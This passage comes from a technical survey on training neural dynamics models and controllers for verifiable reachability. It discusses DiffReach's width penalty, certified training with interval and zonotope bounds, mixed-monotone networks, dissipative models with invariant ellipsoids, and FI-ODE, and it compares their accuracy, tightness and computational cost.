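The schedule, or curriculum, increases the horizon from a single step to its target length and smoothly reduces the radius from a larger starting value to its target. Shen and Chou describe the horizon's increase as logarithmic.

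The same loop can train a neural controller, with a tracking loss replacing the prediction loss. The tracking loss compares the network's actions with those of an existing controller and the resulting states with the recorded ones. For the task of pushing a T-shaped block, Shen and Chou first train a continuous-time model of the dynamics, then hold it fixed while they train the controller.

The paper does not give the value of $\lambda$, and it describes the two schedules only by their general shape. Shen and Chou link to their code, which may contain these settings. The paper also has no experiment that drops the curriculum or replaces the sum of widths with another measure, so the results show the effect of the whole method but not which parts of it matter.

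A single value of $\lambda$ would be a weak basis for comparison in any case. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) studied classifiers, where a similar weight trades ordinary accuracy against provable robustness, and tuned each method over the whole range of trade-offs. They found that many published settings were poorly tuned and that recent progress was much smaller than earlier papers had suggested.

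### Why the radius shrinks here and grows in classifiers

In certified training of a classifier, the network gives each class a score, and the verifier bounds the scores over a box of radius $\epsilon$ around a training image. The loss uses the worst case, which is the lowest score for the correct class and the highest score for every other class. If the correct class still has the highest score in this case, the image is verified, because no change of up to $\epsilon$ per pixel can alter the predicted class.

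The best-known version, which Gowal and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses interval bounds. Training starts with the radius $\epsilon$ at 0 and raises it slowly. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) explains that with a fixed radius the bounds can be too loose for training to succeed, especially in deep networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the increase took 150 epochs (passes through the training data). The weight on the worst-case loss also rose gradually, and changing either this weight or $\epsilon$ too fast could stop training from converging.

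Shen and Chou give a similar reason for their curriculum. They say that training can become unstable when the horizon is long and the radius is large, because the model may produce huge reachable sets early in training. This explains why the horizon starts short, but on its own it would also justify starting with a small radius.

A likely explanation is that the horizon matters much more than the radius. Suppose every step makes the enclosure 1.5 times wider and the initial width is 0.2. Over ten steps the widths add up to 34, whereas a single step from a box ten times as wide gives only 3. Training can therefore use a wide box while the horizon is short and reduce the radius as the horizon grows. A classifier's depth is fixed, so its schedule can keep the early bounds small mainly by changing the radius.

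### Earlier penalties on the size of a set

Penalties on set size are older than their use in dynamics models. In 2019, Morawiecki and colleagues added the squared widths of the interval bounds at every layer to the loss for interval training:

$$L = \kappa\, L_{\text{ordinary}} + (1 - \kappa)\, L_{\text{worst}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \| u_k - l_k \|^2$$

Here $l_k$ and $u_k$ are the lower and upper limits at layer $k$, and $\kappa$ balances the ordinary loss against the worst-case loss. The last term gives every layer a gradient from its own widths, whereas without it an early layer gets its gradient only through all the layers after it. The sum over time steps in DiffReach does the same for each step of a rollout, because the steps act like the layers of a very deep network.

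The penalty term made training faster and more stable. After 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, the verified error (the share of test images that the verifier could not prove correct) was more than 20 percentage points lower than with plain interval training. When the researchers raised $\epsilon$ 2.5 times faster than usual on the MNIST handwritten digits, training converged with the penalty but not without it.

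But the final results were mixed. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the penalty lowered the smallest network's verified error from 60.87% to 53.97%, but raised the largest network's from 52.37% to 59.16%. The largest network's ordinary error more than doubled, from 20.00% to 42.62%. Morawiecki and colleagues suspect that they trained their largest networks for too long, since they kept settings that others had tuned for plain interval training. The penalty also has no separate weight in the formula, so they could not reduce its strength.

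#### Set-based training

In 2024, Koller and colleagues replaced the worst-case loss with a direct penalty on the output set, which they enclose in a zonotope $\mathcal{Y}$ with centre $c$:

$$L = (1 - \tau)\, L_{\text{ordinary}}(c) + \frac{\tau}{\epsilon}\, \|\mathcal{Y}\|_F$$

The size measure is the F-radius, divided here by the number of outputs, and $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the size of the output set relative to the input set, so $\tau$ keeps roughly the same meaning when the radius changes. DiffReach's penalty does not include this division, although its radius changes throughout training.

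Koller and colleagues call the derivative a gradient set because every point in the output set has its own gradient. The gradient of the F-radius is proportional to the generators, so a small step against it would shorten them all by the same percentage and draw every point towards the centre. A penalty on the interval norm would instead reduce the magnitude of every nonzero generator entry by the same amount.

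The gradients then travel back through the network as zonotopes. At a linear layer, the weight gradient is

$$c'_k\, c_{k-1}^{\top} + G'_k\, G_{k-1}^{\top}$$

where $c_{k-1}$ and $G_{k-1}$ are the centre and generators entering the layer, and the primed symbols are the gradients of those leaving it. The first term is what ordinary backpropagation would give for a single input. The second adds a similar term for every generator, as if each one were an extra training example.

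The table compares this method with interval training on six-layer image classifiers. The verified figures come from a single zonotope calculation per image, without branch and bound. All figures are averages over the best three of five runs.

| Data set | Interval: accuracy | Interval: verified | Set-based: accuracy | Set-based: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.76% | 95.58% | 98.76% | 95.89% |
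| CIFAR-10 | 46.54% | 36.83% | 63.87% | 37.79% |
| SVHN | 72.33% | 46.93% | 82.66% | 39.60% |
| TinyImageNet | 9.62% | 2.89% | 16.70% | 0.02% |

Set-based training was more accurate on all four data sets, but it verified fewer images on SVHN and almost none on TinyImageNet, which has the most classes. On MNIST it produced smaller output sets, as a size penalty should. Their average interval norm was 1.85, compared with 4.77 for interval training and 276 for TRADES, a method that trains on deliberately perturbed images without computing bounds.

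A larger penalty did not always help. In a separate MNIST test, raising $\tau$ from 0 to 0.1 increased the verified share from 89.40% to 94.03% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 98.87% to 97.57%. Raising $\tau$ further to 0.3 lowered both, to 88.91% and 96.59%. The high verified share at $\tau = 0$ is surprising, since the loss then contains no size term. The share is probably high because the loss still uses the centre of the enclosure, which differs from the network's ordinary output and shifts when the bounds are loose.

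#### Relaxation-informed training

The closest recent relative of DiffReach's objective comes from mathematical optimisation. Engineers fit a neural network to a slow simulation or an unknown function, then use a mixed-integer program to find the input that gives the best output. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, trains such networks with the mean squared error plus $\lambda$ times a penalty, and proposes three penalties:

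- the total width of the interval bounds on the inputs of all the hidden ReLUs
- a term that discourages unstable ReLUs, each of which needs a binary variable in the program
- the gap at each training point between the network's output and the bound from a linear program, in which the binary variables can take any value from 0 to 1

Tsay avoids differentiating through an optimisation solver for the third penalty by using the dual variables. A linear-programming solver returns these with its solution, and they measure how a small change in each constraint affects the optimum. The gap also depends on the interval bounds, because they appear as constants in the linear program. Adding the width penalty approximately accounts for this dependence.

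Tsay reports that the penalties cut solving times by a factor of up to 10,000 compared with unpenalised training, at competitive accuracy. The networks make a single prediction instead of a rollout, but the result is relevant to exact reachability, where unstable ReLUs are also the bottleneck. Cutting the 60 unstable ReLUs in the earlier cart-pole estimate to 20 would leave about a million combinations instead of $10^{18}$. DiffReach's penalty might also reduce the number of unstable ReLUs, but only indirectly, because it measures the widths of the states, not the widths inside the network.

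### The paradox of certified training

For classifiers, a tighter bound often makes a worse penalty, even though it measures the reachable set more accurately. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with five kinds of bound and verified each result with the bound used to train it. They measured tightness on one ordinarily trained network, where a tighter bound could verify more images as the radius increased.

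| Bound used in training | Tightness | Verified | Continuous | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | Low |
| hBox (intervals for unstable ReLUs only) | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | Low |
| CROWN on the output, intervals inside | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | High |
| Zonotope | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | High |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | High |

The loosest bound gave the best result. Yet Jovanović and colleagues prove that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter bound could never do worse. The hBox bound is strictly tighter than the interval bound and still gave a worse result, so the problem must lie in the optimisation. They attribute it to the two properties in the table's last columns.

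Continuity means that a small change in the weights never makes the bound jump. CROWN's bound is often discontinuous because of how it chooses the lower line for an unstable ReLU. A common version uses the line 0 if the input range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and the line $z$ otherwise. Consider $\text{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$ with $x$ between −1 and 1 and a single weight $w$. For any $w$ between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. CROWN's lower bound is also 1 while $w$ is zero or negative. When $w$ becomes positive, CROWN switches lines and the bound becomes $w$, which drops it from 1 to almost 0. The width of the enclosure jumps from 1 to 2, and the gradient just before the jump does not reflect this change.

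DiffReach should avoid this particular jump when it bounds a ReLU network, because its shared slope changes smoothly with the input range, as a zonotope's does. By the same reasoning, its bounds would be highly sensitive, like the zonotope's.

Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. When the first layer's weights move along a straight line, interval bounds are piecewise linear. Zonotope and CROWN bounds contain the ratio $u/(u-l)$ for each unstable ReLU, and later layers add and multiply these ratios, producing a ratio of two polynomials. For two hidden layers of 100 units, Jovanović and colleagues' formula allows a degree of up to 60,000. Actual networks may stay far below this limit, but such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

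These two properties explain why intervals perform best, but they explain the order of the other methods less well. The mixed method in the third row has both faults, yet it came second or better in four of the six combinations of data set and network in the main comparison, and narrowly beat interval training in one.

A more controlled experiment supports the role of continuity. Jovanović and colleagues loosened the interval bounds, either smoothly or with added jumps. At one level of looseness, the smooth version verified 80.0% of images. A version with a few jumps was slightly tighter and verified 81.8%, but one with very many jumps verified only 57.0%. Tighter bounds therefore help when the loss surface is otherwise similar, but frequent jumps can outweigh that benefit. They also tried to repair the tighter bounds, but fixing one property often damaged another, and no repaired version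 beat plain intervals.

Set-based training is a partial exception. When Koller and colleagues compared bounds within their own method on MNIST, verified accuracy was 96.13% with zonotopes and 95.35% with intervals. Their loss penalises the size of the whole set rather than the worst-case scores, which may make a difference, but a gap of less than one percentage point on an easy data set is weak evidence.

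### Newer results, and what they imply for rollouts

Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that methods based on interval bounds still give the best results for classifiers, even though the bounds are loose. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, repeats the explanation that loose bounds train better because they are smoother and more continuous.

The main change in newer losses is that they combine the bound with the loss at a perturbed input found by search. The bound is an upper limit on the true worst-case loss, and the loss at the perturbed input is a lower limit. One version takes a weighted average of the two. Another, SABR, computes the bound over only a small box inside the full input box. This makes SABR's training bound unsound, but it doesn't affect the final guarantee, because a separate verifier checks the finished network over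 the full box. De Palma improves results further by training the network to imitate the internal features of a second network trained only on perturbed inputs.

Training a dynamics model could use the same idea, with a penalty that mixes the enclosure's width and the spread of sampled rollouts. This could reduce the influence of the enclosure's looseness on the gradient. DiffReach penalises only the enclosure.

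All these results on the paradox come from classifiers. Shen and Chou trained with only one kind of bound, so their experiments don't test whether a looser one would have worked better over many steps. Intervals may lose their advantage in rollouts for two reasons. A rollout uses the same weights at every step, so even an interval bound becomes a complicated function of them. In the scalar model, the width after $t$ steps is $0.2a^t$, a polynomial of degree $t$ in $a$. And for models that predict a change in the state, the interval method can push the weights in the wrong direction, as the earlier example of $x' = x - kx$ showed. But if sensitivity grows with depth in rollouts as it does in classifiers, long horizons would make tight bounds harder to train with too.

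A direct test would be to train the same dynamics model with interval, zonotope and CROWN penalties over a range of $\lambda$, then evaluate every resulting model with the same tight verifier. Using the same verifier matters because a model may look unusually good under the kind of bound used to train it.

### The cost of each training step

The choice of bound also determines how much computation training needs. The table shows the number of multiplications needed to bound one tube, divided by the number in one ordinary single-step prediction. The figures are for a model with five state coordinates and three hidden layers of 96 units, the size of the discrete-time model that Shen and Chou train to push the block, with every unit treated as an unstable ReLU.

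| Method | 1 step | 10 steps | Growth with horizon $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 2 | 20 | $T$ |
| Zonotope, boxed after every step | 150 | 1,500 | $T$ |
| Zonotope, all generators kept | 150 | 14,460 | $T^2$ |
| CROWN, one step at a time | 111 | 1,106 | $T$ |
| CROWN, all steps jointly | 111 | 27,476 | $T^2$ |

The zonotope counts are high because every generator needs its own pass, and each step can add 288 generators. CROWN's backward pass for each hidden layer carries a set of coefficients for each of the layer's 96 units, and joint analysis must also propagate these coefficients back through all the earlier steps.

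DiffReach is closest to the fourth row, but it passes an affine form from step to step instead of a box. Its shared slopes give both bounds the same coefficients, which should also save up to half the work. By this count, it would need 25 to 50 times less work than joint CROWN at ten steps. That explains only part of the roughly 100-fold speed-up that Shen and Chou measured on a network with the same hidden layers and horizon.

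Running time on a GPU won't follow these counts exactly, because a GPU does many multiplications in parallel. The interval method's advantage of about 50 to 1 over stepwise CROWN may therefore be smaller in practice.

Memory can be a stricter limit than time. Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every step until the backward pass reaches them, so the memory needed for a tube grows with the horizon even with intervals, and grows faster with joint analysis. Jovanović and colleagues ran out of memory trying to train with CROWN on a four-layer image classifier, which makes only one prediction per input.

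## Model architectures with bounds built in

Some types of model have bounds that are quick to compute, tight or finite by design, whereas a reachability penalty trains a general-purpose network to have small enclosures. Two ordinary predictions are enough to bound one step of a mixed-monotone network. The trajectories of dissipative models provably stay bounded forever. FI-ODE, a related method, builds less into the network but trains it so that a verifier can prove its trajectories never leave a chosen set.

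### Mixed-monotone networks

A function is monotone if raising any of its inputs never lowers any of its outputs. Over a box, it takes its smallest values at the lower corner, where every input is at its lower limit, and its largest values at the upper corner. Evaluating the function at these two corners therefore gives exact bounds on each output.

Most functions aren't monotone, but many have a decomposition function. This is a function $d(x, y)$ that equals $f(x)$ when $y = x$, never decreases as $x$ increases, and never increases as $y$ increases. For every $x$ in a box with lower corner $\underline{x}$ and upper corner $\overline{x}$,

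$$d(\underline{x}, \overline{x}) \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; d(\overline{x}, \underline{x})$$

The upper bound holds because $f(x) = d(x, x)$, and raising the first argument to $\overline{x}$ and lowering the second to $\underline{x}$ cannot decrease $d$. The lower bound follows in the same way. A function that has a decomposition function is called mixed-monotone.

The simplest case is a difference of two monotone functions. If $f = g - h$, then $d(x, y) = g(x) - h(y)$ is a decomposition function. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build a network in this form:

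$$\Phi = \Phi_+ - \Phi_-$$

Both subnetworks are monotone because they use the absolute value of every weight and only increasing activation functions. Evaluating them at the two corners gives an enclosure from $\Phi_+(\underline{x}) - \Phi_-(\overline{x})$ to $\Phi_+(\overline{x}) - \Phi_-(\underline{x})$.

Interval bound propagation gives exactly the same limits on this network. Because the weights are non-negative, every unit in a subnetwork reaches its upper limit at the same corner. In an ordinary network, units can reach their limits at different inputs, which loosens the result. Here the only looseness comes from the final subtraction, which pairs $\Phi_+$ at one corner with $\Phi_-$ at the other.

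How much looseness this adds depends on how the network splits the function. Fingerhut and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - |x - 1|$ for $x$ between 0 and 2, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. One way to write it is

$$\Phi_+(x) = x, \qquad \Phi_-(x) = 2\max(x - 1, 0)$$

The enclosure then runs from $0 - 2$ to $2 - 0$ and has size 4. Another way is

$$\Phi_+(x) = \min(x, 1), \qquad \Phi_-(x) = \max(x - 1, 0)$$

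This gives an enclosure from −1 to 1, which has size 2. The function is the same in both cases, and its exact range has size 1.

The example also shows why the choice of activation function matters. A subnetwork with non-negative weights and only ordinary ReLUs is convex, so its slope never decreases. If both subnetworks are convex, 4 is the smallest possible enclosure for this function. The better version needs $\min(x, 1)$, whose slope drops to zero. The networks in the paper can represent it because they divide their hidden units equally between $\text{ReLU}(z)$, $-\text{ReLU}(-z)$ and $\tanh(z)$.

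### The total-variation lower bound

The loss is the prediction error plus a multiple of the enclosure's interval norm:

$$L = \|\Phi(x) - t\|^2 + \beta\, \|\text{enclosure of } \Phi \text{ over } [x - \epsilon,\, x + \epsilon]\|_I$$

Here $t$ is the target and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The loss covers one step and uses a fixed radius, and $\beta$ rises in stages so that the network fits the data first. Evaluating both terms takes three forward passes. The penalty uses interval bounds, which gave the best training results in the classifier experiments of Jovanović and colleagues. These bounds are usually loose, but the architecture removes much of the looseness.

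Training cannot make the enclosure smaller than the function's total variation. For a function of one variable, this is the total distance its value moves up and down as the input goes from one end of the interval to the other. In the example, the value rises by 1 and falls by 1, so the total variation is 2. With several inputs, it is the largest sum of absolute changes in the function's value along any sequence of points in the box in which no coordinate decreases. With several outputs, the bound is the sum of their total variations.

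The proof starts from the width of the enclosure, which for each output is the rise in $\Phi_+$ from the lower corner to the upper corner plus the rise in $\Phi_-$ between the same corners.

Between neighbouring points in any such sequence, neither subnetwork can decrease, so $\Phi$ changes by at most the rise in $\Phi_+$ plus the rise in $\Phi_-$. Over the whole sequence, these rises add up to at most the size of the enclosure.

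Fingerhut and colleagues also prove that some decomposition reaches this bound. Let $\nu(x)$ be the total variation between the lower corner and $x$. The best decomposition is then

$$\Phi_+ = \tfrac{1}{2}(\nu + \Phi), \qquad \Phi_- = \tfrac{1}{2}(\nu - \Phi)$$

In the example, $\nu(x) = x$ and the formulas give the second decomposition. With one input, the same decomposition is best for every interval. With several inputs, the best decomposition can differ from box to box, so a single network may not be able to reach the bound on every box.

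Even the best decomposition gives exact bounds only if the function has no turning points inside the box. At the peak in the example, the bounds are still twice as wide as the true range.

### Accuracy and tightness

The first test is whether the sign constraints make the model less accurate, as measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the data that the model explains. The benchmarks included a pendulum and a pair of connected water tanks. Without a size penalty, three-layer mixed-monotone networks scored 0.9878 on the pendulum, compared with 0.9942 for unconstrained networks with about as many parameters. On the tanks, the scores were 0.9993 and 0.9997. The small difference on the pendulum means that the unexplained share roughly doubles, from 0.58% to 1.22%, and this error could compound in a rollout.

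The table shows how the penalty affects three-layer networks on the tanks and on a wavy function of one variable. Tightness is the enclosure's size divided by the size of the sampled range.

| $\beta$ | Wavy function: $R^2$ | Wavy function: tightness | Tanks: $R^2$ | Tanks: tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9846 | 1.821 | 0.9999 | 1.883 |
| 0.01 | 0.9857 | 1.024 | 0.9998 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.9883 | 1.004 | 0.9985 | 1.000 |
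| 0.2 | 0.9803 | 1.000 | 0.9852 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.9392 | 1.000 | 0.8646 | 1.000 |

A small penalty removes nearly all the looseness with hardly any loss of accuracy. The total variation is never smaller than the range, so a tightness of 1.004 also puts the enclosure within 0.5% of the lower bound. After that, a larger penalty can shrink the enclosure only by flattening the function, which lowers accuracy. Here the penalty first removes looseness and then flattens the function, whereas a reachability penalty on a general network mixes the two effects.

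The 0.5% figure is an average that gives little weight to boxes around a turning point, because the researchers average the enclosure sizes and the range sizes before dividing, and the range around a turning point is small. The tanks are also an easy case because raising either water level never lowers a later level, so the true map to the next state is monotone and has an exact decomposition.

For the comparison with other verifiers, Fingerhut and colleagues trained mixed-monotone networks on the wavy function without a penalty and bounded the same networks with several methods. One, α-CROWN, is a version of CROWN that optimises the slopes of the lower lines for each box.

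| Layers | Two-pass enclosure | Zonotope | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

On eight-layer networks, the two-pass enclosure is 5.1% larger than α-CROWN's and takes about 1/20,000 of the time to compute. It is by far the loosest on two-layer networks. Training with the penalty would probably reduce this gap, but the table has no results for this.

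The method's bounds also stay tight when many inputs are uncertain. On a function with 20 inputs, its tightness was 1.07, compared with 1.77 for zonotopes on an unconstrained network. The paper's main text also gives a ratio of 360 for zonotopes with 100 inputs, but that figure deserves little weight. At least one of the unconstrained networks used to produce it had an $R^2$ below 0.9, and the researchers say they don't compare methods on such cases.

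### Boxes over many steps

Fingerhut and colleagues bound a rollout by using each step's box as the input to the next. They tested this on the tanks with a constant inflow, for up to 40 steps of four seconds. They trained three networks at each depth and ran each from 20 starting boxes.

The mixed-monotone enclosures stayed close to the sampled reachable sets. For comparison, the researchers propagated zonotopes through unconstrained networks. With three layers, the zonotopes' tightness rose from 1.3 to 4.3 over 33 steps. With eight layers, their median size passed one million after 11 steps, although the sampled sets were shrinking. Sizes varied widely between runs, and 19 of the 60 runs stayed below a size of 10.

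Merging generators to save memory did not cause the blow-up. Keeping ten times as many generators made the zonotopes about ten times smaller after 20 steps, but they began to diverge at the same step. The experiment changed both the network and the bounding method, and the mixed-monotone networks also trained with a size penalty, so the results can't show how much each difference contributed.

Enclosing the reachable set in a box after every step does not loosen the bounds for the tanks, because the system is monotone. The lower and upper corners of one box map to the lower and upper corners of the next, so after any number of steps both corners are the endpoints of real trajectories, and no tighter box exists.

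This stops being true when the dynamics rotate the state. The earlier 45-degree rotation is

$$x_1' = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad x_2' = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A mixed-monotone network can represent a 45° rotation exactly, with $x_1/\sqrt{2}$ in $\Phi_+$ and $x_2/\sqrt{2}$ in $\Phi_-$ for the first output. The box still grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ with each step. Better training can't reduce this growth, because the one-step bounds are already as tight as possible. A swinging pendulum's state also rotates in the plane of angle and velocity, so it would have been a harder test than the tanks, but the paper's multi-step results for mixed-monotone networks cover only the tanks.

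Tightness also depends on what the network predicts. On the tanks, eight-layer networks had a tightness of 1.08 when they predicted the next state and 1.37 when they predicted the change in state. The next state is monotone in the current one, but the change need not be. For example, a fuller tank drains faster, so its level drops more.

### Dissipative models and invariant ellipsoids

In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate exponentially, so even an exact reachable tube soon becomes too wide to predict individual states. Many such systems are also dissipative, meaning that every trajectory eventually settles into a bounded region. A model can still be useful if its long rollouts stay in that region and visit each part of it as often as the real system does. An ordinary network does not guarantee this, and its rollouts can grow without limit.

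Tang, Sapsis and Azizan (2024), in *Learning Dissipative Chaotic Dynamics with Boundedness Guarantee*, prevent this with a Lyapunov function, which acts like a measure of energy. They use

$$V(x) = (x - x_0)^\top Q\, (x - x_0)$$

where the centre $x_0$ and the positive definite matrix $Q$ are learned. The states with $V(x) \le c$ form an ellipsoid. For a continuous-time model $\dot{x} = f(x)$, they require at every state that

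$$\dot{V}(x) \le c - V(x)$$

Outside the ellipsoid the right-hand side is negative, so the energy falls, and its excess over $c$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t}$. On the surface the energy can't rise, so no trajectory can leave. Inside, the energy can rise or fall, which allows chaotic motion.

A projection layer enforces the condition. It takes the output $\hat{f}(x)$ of an ordinary network and makes the smallest change that satisfies the inequality:

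$$f^*(x) = \hat{f}(x) - \nabla V\, \frac{\text{ReLU}\left(\nabla V \cdot \hat{f}(x) + V(x) - c\right)}{\|\nabla V\|^2}$$

Suppose the network has learned the unstable model $\hat{f}(x) = 0.5x$, with $V = x^2$ and $c = 1$. At $x = 0.5$ the condition already holds, so the layer leaves the rate of change at 0.25. At $x = 2$ the network's rate is 1, which would move the state further from the ellipsoid, here the interval from −1 to 1. The layer changes the rate to −0.75, so the state moves back towards the interval. The guarantee holds for any network weights, even before training.

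The prediction loss alone doesn't determine the ellipsoid, because a larger one may fit the data equally well. Tang and colleagues therefore add its volume to the multi-step loss:

$$L = L_{\text{multi}} + \lambda\, \text{vol}(B_n) \sqrt{\frac{c^n}{\det Q}}$$

Unlike DiffReach's penalty, this term doesn't require enclosing a rollout, because the ellipsoid's volume depends only on $Q$ and $c$. The data keep the ellipsoid from collapsing, because if it excluded part of the recorded motion, the projection would distort the predictions there. But an ellipsoid's volume, like a box's, varies enormously in scale, which may be one reason the researchers searched for $\lambda$ over values from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-8}$.

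#### Experiments on chaotic systems

Tang and colleagues compared their model with the same network without the projection, using two simplified weather models, Lorenz 63 and Lorenz 96, and approximations of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which can describe flame fronts. In a test with 25 rollouts of 50,000 steps per system, the unconstrained network blew up in 24 rollouts on Lorenz 96 and in 6 on an eight-dimensional Kuramoto–Sivashinsky model. It never blew up on Lorenz 63, where its frequency-spectrum error was slightly lower than the projected model's.

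For a 32-dimensional Kuramoto–Sivashinsky model, they also compared how often the rollouts visit different states with the true distribution. They kept only the two directions of greatest variation and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. With the projection, the divergence fell from 3.06 to 0.84, and on Lorenz 96 it fell from 9.79 to 0.41. Much of this gain comes from avoiding blow-ups, and 0.84 is still a clear mismatch.

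The comparison doesn't include any other way of stabilising a model. On Lorenz 96, both networks were trained on four trajectories of 500 steps each, using only single steps, so training on rollouts might have prevented some of the blow-ups. The guarantee covers the differential equation but not errors from the numerical solver that produces the rollouts.

#### A discrete-time version

A follow-up avoids the solver by working in discrete time. Goertzen, Tang and Azizan (2025), in *ECO*, start from DeepONet, a network that maps one function to another, such as a flow field to the flow field one step later. They require that

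$$V(x_{t+1}) \le \alpha \max(V(x_t),\, c), \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

If the network's output breaks this rule, a projection layer moves it onto the surface of the largest ellipsoid the rule allows. Unlike the 2024 layer, this one doesn't choose the nearest point, so if the ellipsoid is long and thin, it can move an output some distance even when that output is just outside the ellipsoid.

A hard switch between projecting and not projecting would block useful gradients, so the layer blends the two with a sigmoid. The blending lets some outputs fall slightly outside the ellipsoid. Goertzen and colleagues bound the overshoot and show that the guarantee still holds if $\alpha$ is small enough. With their settings, the limit on $\alpha$ is 0.9913, and they use 0.99.

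The loss is the one-step error plus $\lambda/\sqrt{\det Q}$, which is proportional to the ellipsoid's volume for a fixed $c$. For high-dimensional states, $Q$ is diagonal to save computation, so the ellipsoid's axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. Neighbouring grid points in a flow field usually have similar values, and an ellipsoid that can't represent this correlation may be much larger than necessary.

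The table compares the method with an unconstrained DeepONet. The Kullback–Leibler divergence again uses the two directions of greatest variation, and the spectral distance measures the error in how energy is spread across length scales.

| System | Divergence: DeepONet | Divergence: ECO | Spectral distance: DeepONet | Spectral distance: ECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 11.88 | 1.27 | 33.14 | 0.019 |
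| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow) | 5.30 | 0.99 | 11.79 | 0.369 |

The unconstrained network's rollouts left the correct region on both systems, so its spectral distances mainly reflect that failure. ECO's divergences of around 1 show that a bounded model's statistics can still be partly wrong.

### Neural ODEs with certified forward invariance

A set is forward invariant if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves. In *FI-ODE*, Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) train neural ODEs to make a given set forward invariant, then prove that it is. Their main example is a segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over without active control. The segway's equations of motion are known and the network is its controller, but the method treats the two together as one neural ODE.

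They again use a quadratic $V$, here centred on the upright position, and the set of states with $V(x) \le c$. Showing that $V$ decreases everywhere on the set's surface is enough to prove that no trajectory leaves it. This requires no simulation over time, so errors don't accumulate from step to step and there is no wrapping effect.

Training lowers the average of

$$\max\left(0,\; \nabla V \cdot f(x) + \kappa(V(x))\right)$$

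over sampled states, where $\kappa \ge 0$ sets how fast $V$ should fall. The matrix in $V$ is learned as well. Huang and colleagues concentrate the samples on the surface of the set, where the proof needs the condition to hold. They also train against the parameter values that make the condition hardest to satisfy.

The training loss covers only the sampled states, so a low loss isn't a proof. The verifier therefore covers the whole surface with small boxes around grid points and uses CROWN to bound $\dot{V}$ in each box. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates, as it does when splitting an initial set.

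The table shows the share of 1,000 trajectories that stayed in the set. The researchers chose the starting states to make failure as likely as possible, and for the second column they chose the segway's parameters the same way.

| Training | Exact parameters | Parameters off by up to 2% | Proved for exact parameters | Proved for ±2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.0% | 50.4% | No | No |
| Lyapunov loss | 90.2% | 52.6% | No | No |
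| With surface sampling | 100% | 68.9% | Yes | No |
| With worst-case parameters | 100% | 97.8% | Yes | No |
| With both | 100% | 100% | Yes | Yes |

The third row shows the risk of relying on a proof about a model. The controller in that row provably keeps the segway in the set for all time if the parameters are exactly right, but almost a third of the trajectories leave the set when the parameters are off by at most 2%.

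### What each design gives up

Mixed-monotone networks give up little expressive power in principle. The construction behind the lower bound shows that any function with finite total variation over a box is a difference of two monotone functions. But the networks can be harder to train. Non-negative weights can't cancel each other out, so the signal can grow from layer to layer, and Fingerhut and colleagues found that a poor choice of initial weights stopped a network from fitting even the function of one variable. Each output also needs its own pair of subnetworks.

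Dissipative models rule out much more. A drone that flies steadily in one direction leaves every ellipsoid, so a model of its position can't satisfy the condition for long. Even some stable systems fit badly. For example, $\dot{x} = -0.1x$ settles at 0, but it approaches the ellipsoid more slowly than the continuous-time condition requires. If the recordings start at $x = 10$, an ellipsoid centred on 0 must extend to at least 8.9 for the model to represent the data exactly. The volume penalty would then push the model towards settling too fast. The discrete-time condition is more flexible, because the user can choose $\alpha$ close to 1.

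FI-ODE does not restrict the controller's form in a comparable way, but it requires a network smooth enough for CROWN's bounds to be useful and a state with few enough coordinates that boxes can cover the surface. Training can also fail to produce a model whose boundedness can be proved, whereas the projection layers guarantee boundedness.

### Finite horizons and all time

A reachable tube bounds the state at each time step, whereas an invariant set gives a single bound that holds for all time. Suppose $x' = 0.9x$ and the state starts between 0.9 and 1.1. After three steps, the exact reachable set runs from 0.656 to 0.802. The smallest invariant sublevel set of $V = x^2$ that contains the starting states runs from −1.1 to 1.1. It is about 15 times as wide and doesn't show where the state will be at a given step, so a planner that has to pass an obstacle at step 3 needs the tube.

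For the system $x' = 1.1x$, the tube is bounded at every step, but no bounded invariant set contains the starting states. A tube can therefore certify a short manoeuvre by a system that is unstable in the long run. A tube can also be computed for a particular list of actions, while an invariant set needs either a fixed controller or a guarantee that covers every action.

The two kinds of bound can be combined. If a tube ends inside a safe invariant set, and the system behaves from then on as the invariance proof assumes, the model stays safe at all later times. If a model has a known invariant set that contains the initial set, a verifier can cut away any part of the tube outside the invariant set, because the model can't reach those states. This would keep the enclosures finite over long horizons, where DiffReach's sometimes became infinite. None of the papers on these architectures tests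 the combination.

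## What the penalty does to long-horizon accuracy

Small enclosures make a model easier to verify. They might also make its long-range predictions more accurate, because a model that pushes nearby states apart both widens its reachable sets and amplifies prediction errors during a rollout. The evidence for better accuracy is much weaker than the evidence for easier verification.

### How errors build up in a rollout

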